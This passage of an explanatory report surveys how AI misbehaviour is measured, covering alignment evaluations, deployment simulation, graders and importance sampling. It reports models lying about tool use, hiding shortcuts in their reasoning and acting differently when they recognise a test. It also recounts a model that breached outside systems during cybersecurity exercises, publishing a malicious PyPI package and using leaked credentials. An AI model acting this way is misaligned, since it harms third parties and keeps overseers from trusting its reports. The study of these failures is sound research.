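Engineers also choose the predicates, and the agent's software must evaluate them correctly. The software can easily check whether a file is in a protected directory. Ray's example, an assistant that must not email personal data to unapproved recipients, is harder to check because only a fallible classifier can decide whether a message contains personal data. Baheri and Wei's limit does not account for errors in evaluating predicates.

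The predicates must also capture everything in the transcript that affects what happens next. This is the *Markov assumption*, and Baheri and Wei test it by checking whether the outcomes of a call depend on the previous abstract state. They found no significant dependence in any of the 15 sandbox pairs with enough data. When they removed the confirmation predicate, they found significant dependence in four of seven pairs, so the test can detect a missing predicate. But it cannot cover pairs that the agent never visited, which include the harmful routes. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) presents an earlier test for recorded decisions, which also covers only situations in the records.

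Baheri and Wei can allow for small violations of the assumption, but this can raise the limit considerably. If the distribution of outcomes can vary by up to $\eta$ with the agent's history, the limit for $T$ calls may rise by $T\eta/2$. For ten calls, an $\eta$ of 0.01 could use up the entire 5% budget. Even 4,000 records determine a distribution only to within 0.064, so they are too few to establish that $\eta$ is as small as 0.01.

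*An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) shows that when one abstract state covers many real ones, successive records may also depend on each other. Baheri and Wei's proof handles this dependence, but without the Markov assumption their confidence sets contain only the average response over the logged visits. Suppose the logs contain 4,000 harmless deletions in ordinary folders, and one folder the agent never used contains a link to live files. If the predicates don't distinguish this folder from the others, the calculated limit is at most 3.2% per deletion, even with harm on the list. An attacker who directs the agent to that folder can make harm almost certain without changing the abstract state. This gap in coverage lies within a single abstract state, so it can't be detected from the record counts. A predicate for links would solve this particular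 problem, but someone has to think of it first, and if they do so after studying the logs, they need fresh logs for the certificate.

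## Alignment evaluations on a language model's own behaviour

A safety filter limits what an agent can do with its tools, but it can't stop a language model from inventing a source or claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. Developers use *alignment evaluations* to measure how often a model does such things. Nobody knows how to write a certificate for honesty, so these evaluations rely on samples of the model's behaviour.

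### Two samples in every test

Each test draws a context, such as a conversation that ends with a user's question, and then draws a reply from the model. Let $D$ be the distribution of contexts, and let $c(x)$ be the probability of a bad reply in context $x$, just as $c(s)$ was the robot's probability of failing in state $s$. The failure rate per reply is then

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[c(x)]$$

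Suppose $F$ is one in 100,000 for each of two models. The first has the same small chance of a bad reply in every context. The second always fails in one context in 100,000 and behaves perfectly in the rest. If testers draw one reply per context, each draw has the same probability of failure for both models, so testers can't distinguish the models however many replies they draw. But the dangers differ, because someone who wants a bad reply has to ask the first model about 100,000 times, but has to ask the second only once if they know a context where it fails.

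If the testers sample one reply in each of 1,000 ordinary contexts, they have a 99% chance of seeing no failures from either model. This leaves rare contexts untested, along with unlikely replies in common contexts. Sampling many replies to the same prompt can reveal the unlikely replies, but it doesn't test the rare contexts.

### Replaying real conversations

Hard prompts reach some dangerous contexts but, as noted earlier, are a poor guide to everyday failure rates. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published an alternative in June 2026, called *deployment simulation*. It uses the replayed conversations described earlier, which they pick at random from recent traffic and have the new model continue in an environment as close as possible to the real product. Three steps follow:

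1. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
2. Fix the instructions for a grader, which is another language model, and have it count each kind of misbehaviour. These rates are the forecast.
3. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last of these, GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools. They finalised the forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

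A developer deciding on a release mainly wants to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared their method, deployment simulation, with a set of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI uses for nine categories of harmful content. Over three releases, the real rate of a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%). The gap is smaller when minor changes are included, with deployment simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

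Three of the six errors on the hard prompts concerned extremist content. No model gave an unsafe reply to those prompts, so the test showed no change between releases, even though the real rate of unsafe replies rose, fell and rose again.

Deployment simulation also forecasts the rates themselves, and most of its forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. But for GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the nine that changed less. Four of the categories show how uneven the results were, in cases per 100,000 replies:

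| Behaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its browser to do arithmetic and then acts as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted this would become much rarer, but it became about three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors, including this one, to differences between the test environment and the real product.

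The conversations themselves caused less error, even though GPT-5.4 was continuing exchanges that its predecessor, GPT-5.2, had helped to shape. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations in the same test environment, the rates were close to those from GPT-5.2's conversations. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is reassuring for consecutive models in one product, whose users probably ask similar things, but they warn that it does not show what would happen if a new model had very different tools or abilities.

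Forecasts based on older conversations are less accurate. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The main study also excludes conversations with file attachments, so it cannot measure how a model responds to malicious instructions hidden in an attached document.

Agents are harder to replay because their state includes files and services that may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For OpenAI's internal coding agent, Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools, with access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool calls. Another model tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones and chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But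 the original run is less useful to the simulator once the new model acts differently, which may well be when new kinds of failure appear.

### How rare a failure the replay can find

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 samples of its real traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that the search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind that occurs in one in 35,000 samples (about 0.003%) should appear 20 times, and has only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten new kinds at least this common, the chance of missing one or more of them is at most 5%.

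They found no new kind of misbehaviour, but on these assumptions one could still have occurred up to about 29,000 times in a billion replies. The assumption about the search also has little support, because the only new behaviour available to test it on was calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The search would have found calculator hacking before release, but that behaviour was fairly common.

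Replaying conversations is too slow for finding much rarer failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Forecasting from the worst test prompts

Jones and colleagues use the worst prompts in a small test to forecast the worst prompt in a large deployment. This requires $c(x)$ for each test prompt, even when it is far too small for a bad reply to turn up. In most of their experiments, they choose a harmful sentence and use the model's token probabilities to calculate how likely the model is to write it in response to each prompt.

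Let $Q(n)$ be the level that $c(x)$ reaches for only one prompt in $n$. This is roughly what to expect from the worst of $n$ prompts. Each probability becomes a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln c)$, which rises as $c$ rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share should lie close to a straight line:

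$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores. At the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, $S = 1/n$, so the left-hand side is $-\ln n$. Solving for the score and converting it back into a probability gives

$$-\ln Q(n) = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Because $a$ is negative, the right-hand side shrinks as $n$ grows, and $Q(n)$ climbs towards 1.

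Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the harmful sentence, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. The probability has risen from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-6}$, so the size of the exponent has fallen by a third. According to the formula, it falls by a third of its remaining size each time the number of prompts grows by another factor of ten. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a chance of one in 10,000, the worst of 100,000 about one in 460, and the worst of a million about one in 60. A test with one reply to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly not have produced the harmful sentence.

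Many small probabilities can also add up. The chance of at least one harmful reply, with one reply to each of $n$ prompts, is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - c(x_i)\big)$$

If each of 10,000 prompts has a one-in-10,000 chance, the total comes to 63%, although no single prompt is dangerous.

The researchers tested the method on prompts that ask for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with the 72% given earlier for all test sizes. The average error across all test sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts outside a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

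In a second experiment, they varied the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They forecast how likely the model would be, under the worst of these instructions, to choose a misaligned answer, such as one that increases its power. The forecasts were off by five percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than the aligned one. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently when it can choose freely what to do.

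All these forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their prompts in response to the model's refusals, and such attackers could make dangerous contexts far more common than the line predicts.

### When a test looks like a test

Any clues in the context that reveal a test are part of the state, so a model may behave differently without them. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. It recognised at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional evaluations as tests, largely from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, so replaying conversations removes most of the clues.

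It is harder to find out how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the published safety tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, evidence from inside the model linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

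### A situation that nobody had tested

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation.

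Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope, so this situation, like the locked corridor, was outside the tests' support.

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and evaluation, and found no other incident as serious. But this rarity is weak evidence of how the model behaves once it is in such a situation. When Anthropic recreated the exercise in simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. That figure is probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour and the model correctly believed the environment was simulated.

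The figure is lower, though still high, for runs with a real internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

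The model's behaviour also depended on what had happened earlier in the run. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the PyPI incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning at only 1% of its actions. In another experiment, the researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the task's scope shortly before a harmful action. The model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since then. A test that puts the same evidence or rule in a short, fresh conversation would therefore make the model look much safer than it was.

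### Starting a model partway through a transcript

These last experiments, like the earlier test on synthetic transcripts of misconduct, start a model from a chosen point in a recorded run. They estimate $c(x)$ only in that state. To learn about failures in use, a tester has to multiply this estimate by the probability of reaching the state.

One of the four incidents shows why a single recorded run is weak evidence of how a model behaves, even in the states that run reached. An unreleased research model was attacking a company's systems, identified them as real, and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the good outcome in the original run was mostly luck.

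Anthropic also had nine models continue from points just before the harmful actions in three of the incidents. For three of these models, the approximate results from two of the transcripts compare as follows with fresh runs of the simulated exercise:

| Model | Continued the attack in Mythos 5's transcript | Continued the attack in the research model's transcript | Did severe harm in a fresh simulated run |
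|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 77% | 62% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 0% | nearly 100% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 15% | 25% | 33% |

Opus 5 looks perfectly safe from one starting point and as bad as possible from the other, so neither transcript alone is a good guide to what it does in its own runs. The columns also measure different things, since the first two record a single turn, usually after another model's actions, while the last covers a whole run with many chances to do harm. Anthropic cautions against treating the replays as reliable estimates of how often the newer models would misbehave.

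Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the model in the third incident, were each the most likely of the nine models to continue the attack in their own transcripts. This is partly because Anthropic chose transcripts in which those models had already gone wrong. A fair comparison would also need transcripts in which the newer models had gone wrong.

The newer models did less harm than Mythos 5 in fresh runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised the test. Anthropic's simulations do not settle this. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in them, they always stated first that the environment was fake, which was true. The simulations therefore do not show what the models would do if they mistook a real system for a fake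 one.

### What outside reviewers concluded

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. Ordinary rollouts are fairly good evidence against pervasive misalignment, because a model that misbehaved in most situations would soon be caught unless it could recognise tests. They are much weaker evidence against context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

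Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

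Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. METR has also agreed to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff.

Basing the judgement on capability makes sense when coverage is poor, because a model that cannot cause a catastrophe will not cause one in an untested situation either. Testers therefore don't need to have found every context in which the model would try to. They do need to have measured the model's abilities correctly, and the argument weakens as models become more capable.

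## Model-graded evaluations

Most of the failure rates in the previous section come from a grader, because a million replies are too many for people to read. A grader's *sensitivity* is the probability that it flags a real failure, and its *false-alarm rate* is the probability that it flags an acceptable output. Developers estimate both by comparing the grader's verdicts with human verdicts on a validation sample.

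The sample used to validate the grader creates a second coverage gap. Even if a test reaches a dangerous state and the model fails there, the failure counts only if the grader recognises it, and the validation sample may contain no similar failures.

### When most flags are false

Suppose a model fails on one output in 10,000, and its grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A million outputs would divide up roughly as follows:

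| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable outputs | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

About 93% of the flags are false, and the share of flagged outputs is nearly 11 times the true failure rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows why false alarms matter so much when failures are rare. Missed failures lower the count by the same proportion however common failures are, but false alarms inflate it by roughly the false-alarm rate divided by the failure rate. That ratio is ten here and would be 100 if failures were ten times rarer.

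People can remove the false alarms by reading the 1,080 flagged outputs. The 20 missed failures are much harder to find, because only one in 50,000 unflagged outputs is a failure.

A validation set of 1,000 ordinary outputs would contain 0.1 failures on average, and has a 90% chance of containing none. If it contains none, it can't be used to estimate the grader's sensitivity, and a grader that never flagged anything would agree with people on every output. Even if the grader raises no false alarms on the 1,000 outputs, which has a 37% chance, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the false-alarm rate of only 0.3%, which is 30 times the failure rate.

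People would have to read about a million ordinary outputs to collect 100 failures. Developers can instead take failures from hard prompts or older models, but they would then be measuring the grader's sensitivity to those kinds of failures.

### Correcting the count

If testers know the grader's error rates, they can correct for them. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $q$ the sensitivity, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $p$ the share of outputs that the grader flags. Flags come from both failures and acceptable outputs, so

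$$p = q\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{q - f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as graders, or judges. In the example, $p$ is 0.10799%, and the formula correctly returns one in 10,000.

But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. If validation had put the false-alarm rate at 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected failure rate would be more than twice the true one, and at 0.11% it would be negative.

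*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such negative results to zero. Its grader, GPT-5.4, classified pairs of points from different peer reviews as similar or dissimilar, and wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. With only three errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 9%. If it were 0.7%, and 2.5% of all pairs were similar, the grader would match about 2.9% of pairs. That is below the measured false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so the corrected figure would be zero.

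*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when $q$ is close to $f$. At $q = f$, the grader flags failures and acceptable outputs equally often, so its flags contain no information.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty that remains after correction. In the example, suppose testers want to know the failure rate to within half its value, with 95% confidence. Even if the grader labels unlimited outputs, people would have to check about 2.4 million acceptable ones to measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough. If they ignored the grader and counted failures in a random sample, they would need to read only about 154,000 outputs.

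Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected grader gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. A grader that is right 99% of the time on both failures and acceptable outputs does so only when the failure rate is between about 1% and 99%. They also tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

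When failures are rare, having people read the flagged rollouts works better. False alarms then no longer affect the estimated failure rate, which is the rate of confirmed failures divided by the grader's sensitivity. In the example, people confirm 80 failures per million. If testers can justify a sensitivity of at least 50%, the true rate is between 80 and 160 per million, apart from sampling error. If the grader might miss every failure of some kind, the confirmed failures put no upper limit on how common that kind is.

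In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an automatic check with almost no sensitivity. They tested their company's food and drink ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, while people confirmed 23 distinct defects. With no flags and no false alarms, the correction gives a failure rate of zero for any sensitivity above zero and is undefined at a sensitivity of zero.

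The grader noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmation and the shopping cart under brand voice. In one conversation filed there, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. None of these scores affected the final pass-or-fail decision, which depended only on whether the agent had stopped responding or broken a hard-coded rule. The 0% is therefore the sensitivity of the whole system. A developer who validated only the grader's ability to notice problems would have greatly overestimated the system's sensitivity.

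### False alarms in repeated sampling

Small chances of a false alarm add up over many outputs, just as small chances of a harmful reply do. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the probability of at least one false alarm in 10,000 outputs is again 63%. At the earlier example's rate of 0.1%, it is above 99.99%. If testers count a prompt as dangerous after a single flag, a model that never fails can seem to fail on most prompts.

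*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* finds that Llama-3.1-8B eventually answers 74% of harmful requests, counting a request as answered if the grader flags at least one reply. The paper acknowledges that graders make mistakes, but it reports no human check of the flags and no correction for false alarms. Its results for another model, Olmo-3-7B, limit how much false alarms could explain. The grader flagged at least one of 10,000 replies for only 17.9% of requests to that model. If the false-alarm rate were the same for every reply to either model, it could be no higher than about two in 100,000, and false alarms alone would affect at most about 18% of the requests to Llama. But the models write differently, so the grader may well raise more false alarms on one than on the other.

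A human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives some reason to worry about false flags from the same grader, StrongREJECT. The paper uses it on replies from four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, to direct requests and four kinds of attack. People labelled 6,642 replies that the grader had flagged as harmful, and judged 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. On these counts, about 78% of the flags were false. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but it also reports that the lowest harm scores were the most common, which fits the counts. The proportion of false flags could be quite different for direct requests alone.

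False alarms can also change which attack looks strongest. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a prompt, which gives the grader many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that were genuine.

The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are genuine and they are independent of each other, ten flags have a 92% chance of including at least one genuine one. But flags on the same request may well share a cause, such as a polite refusal that repeats the dangerous wording. Ten flags would then be little better evidence than one, so people still need to read some of them.

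### Outputs unlike the validation sample

Graders often agree closely with people on the fixed test sets that developers use to validate them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four other graders on 2,746 of its labelled replies, half of them harmful. Their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing and varied with the model that wrote the replies. On replies to direct requests, one grader was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma-27B.

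These figures overstate how badly the graders would do on ordinary outputs. StrongREJECT had wrongly marked every harmless reply in the set as harmful, so the set leaves out the plain refusals that any grader would get right. The audit also can't measure how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the replies it had marked as harmless.

Using several graders did not solve the problem because they often agreed on the wrong answer. Average accuracy rose to 70% when the researchers kept only the 41 kinds of harmful request that were easiest to grade. A benchmark limited to those requests gives more reliable results but omits the kinds of harm graders are most likely to misjudge.

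Other changes make graders miss more failures. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of the outputs could raise a safety grader's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. If a new model's style lowered the sensitivity in the earlier example from 80% to 56%, testers who still used 80% in the correction would get a failure rate 30% too low. Eiras and colleagues also tested deliberate attacks, altering harmful outputs so that some graders passed all of them.

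Training can also remove the evidence a grader relies on. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A grader that looked for shortcuts in the reasoning would have shown a large improvement, even if it had passed validation before the training run.

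A grader may also overrate outputs from its own model. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. This doesn't show that safety graders miss more failures by their own model, since a grader that overrates its own work may still detect its own misbehaviour. But it is a good reason to compare the grader's error rates across models, because a correction based on one model's outputs is valid for another only if those rates are the same. The comparison requires human labels for each model.

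The same concern applies to the deployment forecasts. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade other models in the GPT-5 series, with fixed instructions that they had validated but thought might be imperfect. If the grader misses some kind of failure both before and after release, the forecast will match the measured outcome, but both will be too low.

### Combining human and model labels

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from a small sample that people have labelled and uses the grader to make the estimate more precise. Let $h$ be the failure rate that people find in this sample, $p_{\text{sample}}$ the share of the same outputs that the grader flags, and $p_{\text{rest}}$ the share it flags in a much larger set. The estimate is

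$$\hat\theta = h + \lambda\,(p_{\text{rest}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

where testers choose $\lambda$ to minimise the uncertainty. Suppose people find failures in 10% of 1,000 outputs, and the grader flags 14% of those and 15% of another 100,000. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 11%. If the grader is useless, testers can set $\lambda$ to zero and rely on the human labels alone.

The method doesn't require separate estimates of the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, but the human-labelled outputs should be a random sample from the same source as the rest. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate can be wrong otherwise. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, and that 25% of the human-labelled answers are correct, compared with 50% of the unlabelled ones. With $\lambda = 1$, the method would estimate that 40% of the unlabelled answers are correct.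 The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the right answer, 50%, because it requires only that the grader's error rates be the same in both sets. It is therefore the better choice when the human labels come from an older dataset or one with extra failures, provided that the grader's error rates are the same on the new outputs.

Neither method makes up for a lack of failures in the human-reviewed sample. If one output in 10,000 is a failure, reviewers will probably find none in a random sample of 1,000. The estimate then depends entirely on the difference between two flag rates, both of which come mostly from false alarms.

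*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a small human-labelled set with many model labels, but adds limits on how bad the grader can be. These limits can make the estimate more precise when human labels are scarce. For kinds of failure that nobody has labelled, though, the limits are assumptions about untested cases, and testers have to defend them like any other bridge assumption.

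Testers can also rely less on the grader. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, first counts the violations that software can verify and then uses a grader to look for others. Because the grader overcounts violations, the paper's main results are the verified count, as a lower bound, and the uncorrected combined count. It also reports a count corrected for the grader's estimated error rates, but only to show how much the result depends on those estimates. Grader error doesn't affect the verified count, but that count includes only violations for which someone has written a check.

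## Importance sampling

Even a perfect grader can only count the failures that occur, and ordinary rollouts of a good policy contain very few. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in a billion to within 10% takes about 100 billion runs. *Importance sampling* can greatly reduce this number by drawing runs from a *proposal distribution*, in which failures are more common, and counting each failure as less than one to compensate.

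### Reweighting the runs

Suppose that the tester can choose the starting conditions $x$ of each run. In ordinary use these conditions have the distribution $p(x)$, and a run that starts from $x$ fails with probability $c(x)$. The failure rate per run is

$$F = \sum_x p(x)\,c(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,c(x)$$

The second sum only multiplies and divides by the proposal distribution $q(x)$, but it is now an average over runs that start from $q$. The tester can therefore draw $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ from $q$, set $k_i$ to 1 if run $i$ fails and to 0 if it does not, and calculate

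$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,k_i, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The *weight* $w(x)$ is the frequency of the conditions in ordinary use divided by their frequency in the test. If the test makes some conditions 500 times as common as usual, a failure that starts from them counts as 1/500 of a failure.

This estimate is correct on average if $q(x) > 0$ wherever $p(x)\,c(x) > 0$. The proposal can leave out conditions from which the policy never fails, but testers seldom know which those are. If it leaves out conditions from which the policy can fail, the estimate is too low on average by the amount those conditions add to $F$.

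Conditions that never occur in ordinary use have a weight of zero. If the door to the wet corridor is always locked, the testers can unlock it in their simulator and watch the parcel robot crash every time, but the estimated crash rate remains zero, which is correct for deliveries with the door locked. Importance sampling can measure failures in rare states with fewer rollouts, but it can't measure the danger of states outside the support of $p$.

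### Choosing the proposal

Suppose now that the side corridor is unlocked and only sometimes slippery. The robot takes it on one delivery in 1,000, and we call these deliveries region B. It crashes on 10% of them and on no others, so its overall crash rate is one in 10,000.

With plain sampling, the standard error of the estimated rate, as a share of the rate itself, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-F}{nF}}$$

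To get this down to 10%, the testers need about a million deliveries, which will include about 100 crashes.

In a simulator they can block the main corridor on half of all deliveries instead. Region B then has a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Each delivery adds 0.002 to the sum with probability 0.05, and otherwise adds nothing. The mean is 0.0001, as it should be, and the variance is

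$$0.05 \times 0.002^2 - 0.0001^2 = 1.9 \times 10^{-7}$$

This variance is 19 times the square of the mean, so a relative standard error of 10% requires $19/0.1^2 = 1{,}900$ deliveries. These include about 95 crashes, nearly as many crashes as in the million ordinary deliveries.

For any proposal, the variance of one term in the estimate is

$$\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2\,c(x)}{q(x)} - F^2$$

The proposal affects only the first part. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that part is at least $\big(\sum_x p(x)\sqrt{c(x)}\big)^2$, and it reaches this minimum when

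$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\sqrt{c(x)}}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\sqrt{c(x')}}$$

Uesato and colleagues derive this result for runs whose outcome depends partly on chance. Because of the square root, starting conditions that lead to failure 1% of the time get a tenth of the emphasis given to conditions that always lead to failure, rather than a hundredth. For the robot, the best proposal sends every delivery into region B and requires 900 deliveries.

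If the starting conditions fully determine the outcome, $c(x)$ is always 0 or 1, and the best proposal draws only conditions that lead to failure. Every run then fails with a weight of $F$, so a single run gives the right answer. But calculating that weight requires already knowing $F$, so in practice testers can only try to approximate this proposal.

### A region that the proposal almost never visits

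Suppose the robot also uses a loading ramp on one delivery in 2,000 (region C) and crashes on 20% of those deliveries. These crashes add 0.0001 to the crash rate, raising it to 0.0002. The testers haven't thought of the ramp, and their way of setting up deliveries sends the robot there only once in 100,000 runs.

The proposal still meets the support condition, so the estimate is still correct on average. But a test of 1,900 deliveries has a 98% chance of never visiting the ramp, and a 99.6% chance of containing no crash there. Without a crash on the ramp, the estimated rate is about 0.0001, half the true value. In most of the remaining 0.4% of tests, one crash on the ramp, with a weight of 50, adds 50/1,900 to the estimate, bringing it to about 0.026, more than 130 times the true rate. The testers run only one test, and these errors cancel out only over thousands of tests.

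They would see no sign of the error in a typical sample. Their calculated standard error would be about 10%, so they would report a rate of 0.0001, give or take 0.00001, when the true rate is ten standard errors higher. They could check whether the weights of all the runs average 1, as they should in expectation. But leaving out region C lowers the expected average only to 0.9995, too small a change to detect in a test of this size, where chance alone moves the average by about 0.02.

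Reducing the true relative standard error to 10% would take about 12.5 million deliveries with this proposal, 25 times as many as with plain sampling. It would take about 630 with the best proposal, which divides the deliveries between B and C.

*Defensive importance sampling* limits the weights by mixing in some ordinary runs, drawn from $p$. If these make up a tenth of the total, no weight can exceed 10, and the test needs at most about ten times as many runs as plain sampling. In this example, it needs 2.1 million runs. The mixture prevents absurdly high estimates but does little to find the ramp. A test of 1,900 deliveries would include 190 ordinary ones, with only about a 2% chance that any of them crashes at the ramp.

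### Learning from weaker agents

A tester who knew $c(x)$ could calculate the best proposal, so one approach is to train a network to predict $c(x)$. But the network needs many examples of failure, and the simulated humanoid described earlier fell so rarely that collecting enough falls would take longer than training the humanoid did.

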